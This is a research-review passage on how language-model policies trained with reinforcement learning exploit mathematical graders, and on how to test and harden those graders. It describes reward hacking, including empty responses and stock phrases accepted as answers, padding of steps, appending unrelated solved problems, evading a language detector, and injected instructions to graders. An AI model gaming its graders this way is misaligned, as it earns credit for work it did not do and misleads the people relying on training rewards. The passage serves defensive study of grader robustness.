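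Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten of these runs, but the damage ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original two runs. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports the formula's numbers.

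The padding result should transfer to mathematics better than the outcome-only result. Step checkers that average their scores have a known weakness to padding, and the sufficiency grader rewards it for a similar reason. The outcome-only result probably doesn't carry over to hard problems. The policy already chose correctly between allow and block almost every time, so rewarding that choice taught it nothing, whereas a model still has room to improve on the final answers to hard problems.

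### Are noisy graders tolerable?

Several studies have concluded that a grader can make many mistakes and still train a model well, while others report that training collapses. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of mistake the grader makes. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. Systematic errors also depend on other features of the problem or response, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

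Training can tolerate some grading errors, most clearly when they are random. A correct response earns a reward with probability equal to the grader's recall, and a wrong one with probability equal to its false positive rate. Youden's J is the recall minus the false positive rate. A grader with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has J = 0.85, so correct responses still earn far more on average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which perfect learning is possible whenever J is above zero, and training collapses when J is below zero. It also cites Lv and colleagues, who found little loss with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random, and Cai and colleagues, who found a larger loss.

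Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python programming problems, where running the code supplies an accurate grade. With probability p, they inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. This reverses every advantage in the group, apart from the effect of a fixed penalty for bad formatting, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

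At p = 20%, the policy gets 60% of the normal signal, which still points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues' main model, Qwen3 8B, scored within one percentage point of its noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The score dropped substantially at 40%, but the researchers claim no general threshold.

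Inverting whole groups is also fairly mild noise, because it never scrambles the order of attempts within a group. Inverting the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10% gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for group noise at the same rate and 0.900 without noise. Each comparison is based on a few runs.

More importantly, they drew the errors afresh each time, so no response could trigger one reliably. Their runs with language models as graders are closer to real use. The best score was 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model predicted whether the code would pass, and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did. With the smaller grader, the score then fell to 0.652 by the end of training while the grader's rewards kept rising. That final score is still well above the 0.487 before training, so even a poor grader was better than none in that run, although it was clearly not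 "good enough" by the standard of the other runs.

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. With an accurate grader, the models' true reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

| Planted error | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
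| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common notation | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Longer delay, then learning |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
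| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Both models learned to avoid the false negatives. When the grader rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that caused errors in the language detector.

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from what else the policy writes with the word. With "Certainly", it put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic as before. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues capture this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

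C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A\*(y)

where Sₜ is the set of responses that contain the trigger and A\*(y) is the advantage that an exact grader would give response y. If C(t) is positive, responses with the trigger are better than average, and rewarding them tends to stall learning. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training reinforces bad work and the policy collapses. A rare trigger with a negative value usually dies out. On this account, "Solution" as a complete response is about as bad as a trigger can be, because a response with no answer is never correct.

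A grader's false positive rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well the trained models performed. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. But it trained worse models, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

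Using the exact grader for one step in ten largely repaired the runs that had stalled. The run that collapsed needed it for every second step. In most cases the policies kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so the policies learned only from the steps that used the exact grader.

According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the grading of GSM8K and found that false negatives did more damage than false positives. This is consistent with the results above, though they seem to show the opposite, because a policy cannot learn to produce a random false positive. Random false positives reward different wrong answers each time, so their effects partly cancel out, while each false negative removes the reward for a correct answer.

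The reassuring results therefore apply mainly to random errors, and the known errors of mathematical graders are mostly systematic. A master key produces systematic false positives, so tolerance of 20% random noise is very weak evidence that a grader that accepts a colon as an answer is safe. Rule-based checkers produce systematic false negatives when they reject correct answers. These are usually less dangerous, since a policy can often learn to write its answers in a form that the rules accept, but it can't if the rules reject every form of the answer to some type of problem. Huang and colleagues found that further training did not close the gap between rules alone and rules with a language model, which suggests that some of the loss was permanent.

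The policy's earlier training also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models under noisy rewards and attributes their different behaviour largely to how much mathematics they had seen beforehand. Further pre-training on mathematical text made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen models do. Many experiments on noisy rewards use Qwen models, whose tolerance of noise may partly reflect mathematics they had already learned.

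## Whether answer checking or step checking is easier to fool

During training, policy models have learned to fool both answer checkers and step checkers. It is hard to say which kind is easier to fool in general, because the arguments on each side depend on assumptions that are true of only some graders.

### The case for answer checkers

A reference answer determines which final answer is correct before the grader reads the solution. If the reference for the tank problem is 16, then 18 is wrong however well the student argues for it. The comparison also requires only a few characters of the student's text, so padding or flattery elsewhere should not affect the verdict.

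This argument mostly holds for rule-based checkers, which discard almost everything except the final answer. It is weaker for language models, which read the whole response. Some of them also accepted empty responses to most of the problems in a benchmark, despite having the reference. A developer could remove most of the untrusted text by having a program extract the answer first, but the model could still misjudge that answer.

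*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to reward hacking. These models give a whole solution one score for whether its final answer is right. The survey attributes their resistance to checking against known answers, but some of them use known answers only as training labels and have no reference when they grade, so the explanation doesn't apply to them. The survey's only figures on this point are standard deviations of text length in one dataset, 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for solutions, which don't measure how often answer checking or step checking accepts a wrong solution.

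The main objection to answer checkers is that they give credit for a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. This counts as being fooled only if the credit is meant for sound reasoning. The problem is worst when answers are easy to guess. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question earns credit a quarter of the time.

### The case for step checkers

A wrong answer usually comes from a mistake in the working, such as a false calculation or an unsuitable method. A grader that reads the working can find the mistake even when nobody knows the right answer, and can also catch the irrelevant square root in the tank solution. To fool this grader, a student has to hide the mistake in the working it is checking.

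This assumes that the student has attempted the problem. A step checker from the Qwen family gave full marks to a sentence that only announced a solution. A working answer checker would reject that sentence.

Step checkers also read more untrusted text than answer checkers do, and the student controls its length. Most have no reference answer, so they have nothing outside the solution to compare a well-written mistake with. Giving them the reference answer might help, but it could also lead them to judge the answer instead of the steps, as partly happened when Rahman and colleagues gave a labelling model the known answers.

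### Four differences at once

An answer checker typically has a reference answer and returns one verdict, and it is often a program. A step checker is typically a language model that has no reference answer and combines several scores. If the answer checker resists an attack better, the reason could be any of these three differences or the fact that it checks answers instead of steps.

*GenPRM* (2025) describes a step checker that writes and runs code to test a step, then uses the result in its judgement. The calculation is exact, but a model still writes the test, and irrelevant text might influence what it tests. Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that checks final answers without a reference, treating the most common answer among 16 attempts as correct.

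The table sets out the combinations and the main evidence for each.

| What is checked | Reference | Grader | Scoring rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Program | One verdict | About 99% precision on ordinary mathematical answers, with exploitable flaws in specific rules |
| Final answer | Yes | Model | One verdict | Accepted between 0% and 89% of empty responses, depending on the model and benchmark |
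| Final answer | No | Program | Majority vote | Policy learned to repeat the same wrong answer |
| Final answer | No | Model | One verdict | Policy fooled it after about 400 training steps |
| Steps | No | Model | Lowest score | Resisted a token search but gave full marks to an opening sentence |
| Steps | No | Model | Last score | Added tokens tripled a small checker's score but hardly changed a larger one's |
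| Steps | No | Model | Mean score | Extra steps raised one checker's score by over a tenth in 48% of tests |
| Steps | No | Model | One verdict after judging the steps | Policy fooled it within 100 training steps |
| Steps | Yes | Model | Any | Empty |
| Steps | Yes | Program | Any | Empty for mathematics |
| Steps | No | Program | Any | Empty for ordinary written solutions |

Proof assistants such as Lean, which verify every step of a proof, would belong in the last row. But they need the proof in a formal language, so they can't read a student's ordinary solution. The closest evidence for a program with a reference comes from access-control decisions. Arunkumar and colleagues used programs that had the exact rules behind each decision, but those whose scoring rules ignored superfluous reasons still rewarded padding.

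The table's rows can't be ranked because acceptance rates, rises in score and numbers of training steps measure different things. The table is more useful for comparing graders that differ in only one variable. The cleanest such comparison is between scoring rules, where far more edits fooled one step checker when it took the mean of its step scores than when it took the minimum. No pair of attack tests isolates the effect of giving a step checker a reference answer.

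### Direct comparisons

Rahman and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of what the grader checks. They trained two step checkers, one with written explanations and one without, and an outcome grader that gives only a verdict on the final answer. All three started as the same model, and each learned from about 63,000 examples drawn from the same pool of solutions. None has a reference answer, and in the main comparison each supplies only its final verdict as the reward.

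At first, the researchers did not restrict the format of solutions. The policy earned perfect rewards from both step checkers within 50 to 100 training steps, while training with the outcome grader went smoothly until about step 400 and then suddenly collapsed. The policy had learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. On the tank problem, for example, it could answer 18 minutes and then add a correct solution to an easier exercise. The graders gave credit for the appended solution, and accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

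The researchers then required a single final answer with nothing after it. The table gives the average accuracy of the trained policies on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.7% |
| Outcome grader | 33.5% |
| Step checker without explanations | 34.0% |
| Known answers | 38.0% |
| Step checker with explanations | 41.1% |

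The step checker with explanations was one of the first to fail, but it trained the best policy once a simple format rule blocked the attack. How quickly a policy fools a grader is therefore a poor guide to how useful the grader is after a developer fixes the weakness. The half-point gap between the outcome grader and the plain step checker means little, because each year of AIME has only 30 problems and one more correct answer would raise the average by 1.1 points.

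The difference between 100 and 400 training steps favours the outcome grader, but it depends partly on when the policy happened to write its first successful fake, so repeated runs could give a different order. Unlike an answer checker, the outcome grader reads the whole solution and has no reference answer, so the experiment doesn't test the strongest argument for answer checking.

Xu and colleagues made identical edits to the input of an outcome grader and a step checker, both 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Each grader chose the best of eight attempts at a problem. With unedited input, the outcome grader raised average accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, and the step checker raised it to 33.0%. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much of each improvement remained after the edits.

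| Edit | Outcome grader | Step checker |
|---|---|---|
| Question removed | 71% | 77% |
| First half of the steps removed | 71% | 73% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated question | None | None |

The two graders responded similarly to most of the edits. The outcome grader kept three-quarters of its benefit without the second half of the solution, where the final answer normally appears, so it must have been judging the working as well. The edits show which parts of the input a grader uses, but not which grader is easier to fool, because they weren't designed to get a wrong solution accepted.

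In the access-control experiment, the grader that checked only the decision did less damage than the one that rewarded padded reasons, but mainly because it soon gave every response full marks. A grader can seem hard to exploit in training only because the policy's score cannot go any higher.

### Designing a fair comparison

No published study appears to have tested a reference-based answer checker and a step checker on the same solutions with the same attacks. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) is a useful starting point because it trains discriminative and generative versions of both outcome and step graders in one framework. A fair test of robustness would also separately vary whether graders are given the reference answer.

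The smallest useful version of this experiment needs four graders, one for each combination of checking answers or steps, with or without a reference. Researchers should train all four from the same base model on the same problems and solutions. They could combine each step checker's scores by taking the minimum, the mean and the last score in turn, without retraining. Adding a rule-based answer checker would show how much difference it makes to use a program instead of a trained model.

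Before any attack, the researchers should set each grader's pass mark so that all graders accept the same share of ordinary wrong solutions, say 5%. Otherwise, a strict pass mark could make a weak grader look robust. For a grader that answers yes or no, the probability it assigns to "yes" can serve as the score. The researchers should also report recall, the share of correct solutions each grader accepts, at this pass mark, since a strict mark may reject many of them.

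Matching the graders in this way would not remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure. Shihab and colleagues found that a step checker can be the most accurate on unedited solutions and still perform worse than others after harmless edits to the text.

The main test should use solutions in which both the answer and the working are wrong, so that every grader ought to reject them. Solutions with a right answer and wrong working need a separate result, because only the step checkers are supposed to reject those. Each wrong solution should then receive the same edits in the same positions:

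- an empty response in place of the solution
- redundant steps
- a persuasive sentence or an instruction to the grader
- a correct solution to an unrelated problem
- a neutral sentence, as a control

Fixed edits might suit one kind of grader, so the experiment also needs a search for new attacks. The search should get the same number of attempts against each grader, for example 1,000, and the same access to the grader's scores or gradients. The researchers should test the best attacks on new problems and report success after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, because a grader that resists a student's few guesses may still fail when used to train a model. With 500 wrong solutions, a success rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

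If both graders with a reference did much better than both without one, the reference would explain most of the usual advantage of answer checkers. This result seems more likely, because the outcome grader without a reference eventually failed as badly as the step checkers. If the answer checkers did better than the step checkers both with and without a reference, checking fewer claims would itself seem to help.

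### Requiring both checks to pass

Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step checking with outcome checking. The simplest way is to accept a solution only if both graders accept it. This rule would reject a fluent solution that ends in 18, and also the tank solution with the square root if the step checker notices the irrelevant step.

How much this helps depends on whether the two graders make their mistakes on the same solutions. Let a and b be their false positive rates and ρ the correlation between their mistakes on wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that pass both checks is

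ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose that, under attack, the answer checker accepts 200 of 1,000 wrong solutions and the step checker accepts 150.

| How the mistakes overlap | Wrong solutions that pass both |
|---|---|
| Never on the same solution | 0 |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 30 |
| Partly coincide (ρ = 0.5) | 101 |
| Everything that fools the step checker also fools the answer checker | 150 |

In the last case, adding the answer checker gives no more protection than the step checker alone. Requiring solutions to pass both checkers can also lower recall. If the answer checker accepts 95% of correct solutions and the step checker accepts 90%, between 85% and 90% will pass both.

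Two checkers that make independent mistakes on ordinary wrong solutions can still be fooled by the same attack. GPT-4o, used as an answer checker, accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 42.6% of MATH problems. The Qwen step checker gave full marks to almost the same sentence. If it also accepted GPT-4o's sentence on every MATH problem, requiring both checks would still let that sentence through 42.6% of the time. Pairing the step checker with a rule-based answer checker would block the sentence every time, because it contains no answer to extract.

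Training would also search for whatever passes both checks. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of fooling the step checker, an attacker would need five attempts for a better-than-even chance of success. If the two checks made independent mistakes, the chance of fooling both would be 3% per attempt, and the attacker would need 23 attempts. That would hinder a student who can submit only once, but not a training run that samples millions of responses.

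Adding the scores together is weaker than requiring both to pass. Rahman and colleagues tested the reward

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are correct according to the grader, and y is 1 if its final verdict is yes and 0 otherwise. A rejected solution with three correct steps out of four gets 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into twelve, the reward rises to 0.37, although the mathematics is the same. The policy learned to do this, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that they compared.

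A stricter rule worked better. It reinforced a step only if the grader judged both the step and the whole solution favourably, and discouraged a step only if the grader judged both unfavourably. Average accuracy reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when the final verdict alone set the reward. However, without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy learned to inflate this reward too. The same model made both judgements, so their mistakes probably overlapped more than those of two separate graders would.

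Some systems instead accept a solution if either grader accepts it. Huang and colleagues did this by having a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. If the two graders accept 20% and 15% of wrong solutions, as in the example, and their mistakes are independent, this approach would accept 320 of the 1,000 wrong solutions, over ten times as many as requiring both graders to accept.

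## Testing and hardening a grader

A grader can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still accept a colon as an answer, so testing must also cover edited solutions, deliberate attacks and training. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources, because a grader that fails them needs repair before the others are worth running.

### Six stages of testing

| Stage | What the grader marks | What to report |
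|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | Ordinary solutions that people have marked | Recall and false positive rate |
| 2. Harmless edits | The same solutions, reworded, reformatted or padded | Share of verdicts that change, in each direction |
| 3. Harmful edits | Correct solutions with a planted error | Share still accepted |
| 4. Known attacks | Empty responses, persuasion and injections from published studies | Success rate of each string |
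| 5. Adapted attacks | Text that a search has optimised against this grader | Success rate on new problems after a fixed number of attempts |
| 6. Training run | Responses from a policy model that learns from the grader's rewards | Gap between the rewards and an independent check |

The first stage needs plenty of wrong solutions, because the false positive rate is calculated only from them. If a grader accepts 5 of 50 wrong solutions, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 3% to 22%. If it accepts 50 of 500, the interval narrows to between about 8% and 13%.

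In the second stage, the direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose a tester pads 400 solutions, and the grader switches from reject to accept on 30 and from accept to reject on 10. If the grader were merely unstable, the two numbers should be about equal. Under McNemar's test, the difference of 20 has a standard error of about √(30 + 10) = 6.3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

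The grader's task determines which edits count as harmful in the third stage, so a test of step checkers should include true but irrelevant steps, such as the square root in the tank problem.

The fourth stage should report results for each string separately, since an average can hide one that always works. Lyu and colleagues found that one 2026 model accepted essentially only one of their 14 strings. A tester who picked ten of the 14 at random would miss it 29% of the time.

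The attacks available in the fifth stage depend on the tester's access to the grader. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a gradient search requires the model's weights, while training a policy requires only its scores. A developer whose grader is a closed model can still have another language model revise its attacks after seeing the scores, as Li, Filippov and colleagues did.

A search can also look for weaknesses that no real text could exploit. Tiwari and colleagues first searched for a single vector, a list of numbers that need not correspond to any word, and adding it alone substantially raised the scores given by the smaller Skywork checker. The best single real token barely raised the checker's average score on new problems. Withstanding the unrestricted search would be strong evidence that a grader is robust, but failing it doesn't show that a student could write text that would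 raise their score.

### Checking the edits

An invariance test works only if its edits are harmless. Tiwari and colleagues required each supposedly harmless edit in PRM-BiasBench to keep the same operations, results and conclusion, but people reviewed only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

Reading only the pairs of original and edited solutions whose scores differ saves time, but it favours the grader. If a supposedly harmless edit breaks a solution and the grader misses the error, the score stays the same, nobody reads the pair, and the test counts the unchanged score as a success. It would be better to read a random sample of all the pairs without seeing the scores.

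The share of faulty edits also limits what the test can detect. Annotators judged 11.3% of Shihab and colleagues' rearranged solutions to be invalid. If every such edit made a correct solution wrong, a perfect grader would change its verdict on 11.3% of the pairs. So a tester who measured a change rate of 10% could not tell whether the grader was at fault.

Programs can check some edits more reliably than people can. Juneja and colleagues use a program that converts the original and edited steps into symbols and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. It also evaluates both steps at several values and looks for differences above one in a million. It works well for equations but can't give a verdict when it can't convert a step into symbols, as with much of the prose in a proof.

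### What a clean result proves

Huang and colleagues tested each pattern of fake answer on 471 problems. If a string's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that a new grader rejects it on all 471 is (1 − p)⁴⁷¹. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.63%, so 471 rejections give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.63% on the success rate. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives almost the same limit, 3/471 = 0.64%.

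The result therefore rules out success rates above about 0.64% with 95% confidence. That limit may be low enough for a school, where a student submits once. In training, if the policy wrote the string in every response, a rate just below the limit would still produce about 640 undeserved rewards per 100,000 responses.

| Trials with no success | Upper 95% limit | Possible successes in 100,000 attempts |
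|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 471 | 0.64% | 640 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The limit applies to each string or pattern separately. To be 95% confident about all 13 patterns at once after 471 clean trials of each, a tester would have to raise the limit to about 1.2% per pattern.

The limit also doesn't apply to strings outside the test. Suppose a tester draws ten strings at random from a large pool and the grader rejects each one on 471 problems. Those 4,710 trials cover only ten strings, so at 95% confidence, up to 26% of the strings in the pool could still work (1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26). Testing 471 strings on ten problems each would take the same number of trials and reveal more about which strings are dangerous, but it would measure each string's success rate much less precisely.

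### How long to train, and what to compare with

A short training run can miss a grader's weakness. A test of 100 training steps would have exposed the weakness in Rahman and colleagues' step checkers, but not in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned answer checker, which held up for about 400 steps or more on mathematical problems. Longer tests take a lot of computing. Each of Huang and colleagues' runs took about three days on 32 H100 processors, or roughly 2,300 processor-hours.

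A developer could speed up the test by first training the policy to begin some responses with phrases that might fool the grader, so that the reward can reinforce them sooner. But this would find only weaknesses the developer already suspects. The developer could also preview the result with less compute by measuring selection error, the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the worse response, before training.

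The independent check should have different weaknesses from the grader. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 responses at each checkpoint, which gives a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points. But GPT-4o accepts some empty responses itself, so it could miss the behaviour the test is meant to detect. A rule-based checker would be a good addition because it rejects a response with no answer. It also rejects some correct answers, so the warning sign is a growing gap between its verdicts and the rewards. The tester should then read some responses, because a change in the policy's notation can also widen the gap.

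A clean run doesn't replace the earlier stages, because the policy may simply have failed to exploit a weakness that they would reveal.

### Teaching an answer checker to reject empty responses

There is less evidence on defences than on attacks. Al Masoud and colleagues considered 863 works on language-model judges and selected 45 for their survey. They note that few earlier surveys focus on security, including defensive strategies.

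One defence is to train the grader on examples of what it should reject. Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 examples that another team had used to train the answer checker Multi-sub RM. Each example consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues picked 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o mini solve them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled each sentence NO. Most of these sentences only state what the solver is going to find.

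They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on all 180,000 examples, producing Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B. As with step checkers, the training penalty grows as the model gives the right label a lower probability.

The table gives the false positive rate over the ten master keys and five benchmarks, and the agreement with human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa. Five of the researchers marked the 500 responses for this comparison without using language models, and decided each verdict by majority vote.

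| Grader | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one key | Agreement with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

Master-RM-7B almost never accepts the keys, and it still agrees with human judgments, so it isn't simply rejecting everything. However, the fragments explain only part of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and was trained on the same examples without the fragments, already accepted the keys only 1.1% of the time on average. On the three mathematical benchmarks, its average was at most 0.1%, so adding the fragments could barely lower it. They helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

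Qwen2.5-72B supplied the original labels, even though it accepted 66.8% of the keys itself. Its labels were good because it was judging genuine attempts, on which it is accurate. A grader can therefore become more robust than the model that labelled its training data.

Some evidence suggests that Master-RM can handle responses unlike its training fragments. None of the ten keys appears among the fragments, and a blank space looks nothing like an opening sentence. On NaturalReasoning, the 7B version still accepted the blank space only 0.1% of the time, compared with 11.5% for Multi-sub RM. It accepted the colon 2.9% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Multi-sub RM.

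All of these responses lack an answer, though, and so do most of the fragments. The grader could have learned to reject responses with no answer, which would not help it reject "18 minutes" followed by an injection or a claim that an expert has checked the work. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work the phrases that come later in a solution, such as those that signal reflection or self-checking. A better test would use the 13 patterns from Huang and colleagues, wrong answers with persuasive text, and strings optimised against Master-RM.

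The method needs only 20,000 short solutions and one pass of training, but it could introduce wrong labels on easy problems, where the first sentence may contain the answer. A solver could begin the tank problem with "240 ÷ 15 = 16, so it takes 16 minutes", and the method would label this correct solution NO. Anyone copying the method should first remove the fragments that a rule-based checker accepts.

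### Training a step checker against a generator of errors

A fixed set of wrong examples can't adapt to what the grader has learned. APRM (Adversarially Trained Process Reward Models), which Juneja and colleagues introduced in November 2025, produces new ones throughout training. A second model, the generator, is trained to change correct steps into wrong ones that the grader will accept. A program checks whether each changed step is wrong, and both models then receive rewards.

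| Changed step | Checker's verdict | Generator's reward | Checker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator earns a positive reward only by writing an error that the checker misses, and it loses a point if its edit leaves the step correct. The generator's and checker's rewards don't always add up to the same total, so the game is general-sum rather than zero-sum.

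Both models started as Llama-3.1-8B and trained on worked solutions from the MATH dataset. They took turns, with one model fixed while the other made five updates. Half of the checker's examples were correct steps, and the other half were errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it wouldn't forget how to spot old mistakes. The updates follow

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η(2F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁))

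where z stands for the settings of both models, η is the size of the update, and −F is the direction that would raise each model's own reward. Counting the latest direction twice and subtracting the previous one reduces the tendency of two competing models to chase each other in circles. Further terms in the rewards discourage each model from moving far from its starting point or repeating a few favourite outputs.

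Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Their proof concerns probabilities over possible outputs, not neural network weights, and they do not claim that training finds the equilibrium.

One example shows how the generator improved. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The problem asks for the chance of a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000 steps, it correctly found that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average, 1/4. The chance of an odd first roll is only 1/3, so the right answer is the weighted average, (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

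The researchers tested the checker by using it to guide four solving models on five mathematical benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest rival method for training step checkers, and a largest gain of 5.3 points, on JEEBench. Neither figure matches their scores for the individual benchmarks, which give an average gain of 2.3 points, a gain of 3.1 on JEEBench, and a largest gain of 5.2, on OlympiadBench. One pair of printed averages, for the solver Gemma-3-27B, differs by 12.6 points, although the scores differ by no more than 6.4 on any benchmark.

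The corrected gain is still useful, and it came on unfamiliar problems. On MATH-500, which is closest to the training data, APRM scored 0.9 points lower than ReST-MCTS. Training with APRM's rewards raised Gemma-3-12B from 76.8% to 86.8% on MATH-500, while rewards based only on the final answer raised it to 80.0%. Since its accuracy rose, the policy trained with APRM cannot have collapsed into writing empty responses, though it might have found a weakness in APRM over a longer run.

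None of these results measures resistance to padding, empty responses or optimised text, and the training may do little to improve it. The program accepts a changed step only if it is between half and twice the original length and differs from it by at most 35% in edit distance. This rules out training on attacks such as replacing a solution with the word "Solution" or adding a paragraph of filler. APRM demonstrates robustness only to subtle mathematical errors, which matter most when a solver is really trying to answer the question.

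APRM still misses some of those errors. It accepted a solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term, and another that applied Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produces this kind of mistake. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS. The method needs correct worked solutions to start from, but no human labels for individual steps.

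### Rules first, then a model

The value of a hybrid checker depends on which language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject. In their main training experiments, Huang and colleagues used the small general model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which raised recall by about 3 points and added 25.7% to the training time. They report precision above 98%, which is true of three of their four datasets but not of the hardest, Skywork-OR1. The table compares different models paired with the rules and shows how often each model, when tested alone, accepted a single symbol as an answer.

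| Second checker | Average recall | Precision on Skywork-OR1 | Single symbols accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96% | 95.4% | 23.6% |
| xVerify-3B | 98% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| General-Verifier | 99% | 98.0% | 5.9% |

The small general model is a poor choice for this job. Across the four datasets, only 68% of the answers it accepted after the rules had rejected them were correct. These errors hardly affect overall precision when the rules have already settled most cases, but they matter more on hard problems. xVerify-3B recovers more correct answers and accepts far fewer symbols as answers.

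A developer could reject any response from which a program can't extract a mathematical expression, which would keep empty responses from reaching the language model. This would lower recall somewhat, because extraction sometimes fails on correct answers, and it wouldn't stop the model from accepting a wrong but persuasive answer.

### Limiting what the grader reads

Removing the question from the prompt prevents most false positives on empty responses in mathematics, but it also removes context needed to grade some answers. It doesn't protect the grader against commands in the response. Passing only the extracted answer to an answer checker, with a limit on its length, would keep out most commands, though a student could put something misleading inside the answer.

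A grader that awards marks needs the whole solution, so its developer can only try to keep the student's text separate from the instructions. Warning the grader about instructions in the student's text takes almost no effort, but most graders remained easy to manipulate despite such warnings in tests by Li, Filippov and colleagues. Separate filters did better but are weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Neither warnings nor filters address padding or confident wording, because these contain no instructions.

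Using a discriminative grader restricts the grader's output rather than its input. xVerify resisted all 13 patterns of fake answer and remained reliable when Huang and colleagues used it as a source of rewards. The main drawbacks are that a discriminative grader needs labelled examples for training and gives no explanation that a student could challenge.

The 13 patterns were fixed in advance, so xVerify's result is weak evidence of how it would handle strings optimised against it. A discriminative grader may be easier to attack with such strings, because its verdict is a single probability that a gradient search can optimise directly, as Tiwari and colleagues did with the smaller Skywork step checker.

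### Combining several graders

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several graders, for example by requiring all of them to accept a solution. This helps if the graders wrongly accept different solutions. If nine graders each accept 20% of wrong solutions and make independent mistakes, all nine will accept a wrong solution about once in two million cases. Real graders share training data and tendencies, so their mistakes are not independent. If the nine provide only as much information as two independent votes, as one finding cited by Gupta and Joshi suggests, the rate is closer to 4%.

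The benefit of combining graders depends on how much their mistakes overlap, so a developer has to run them on the same problems. On MATH, Zhao and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o did so 42.6% of the time. Given only these rates, both graders could accept it on anywhere from 0% to 42.6% of the problems.

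Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining step checkers with complementary strengths, but they didn't test an ensemble. Adding a rule-based checker should help more against empty responses than adding another language model would.

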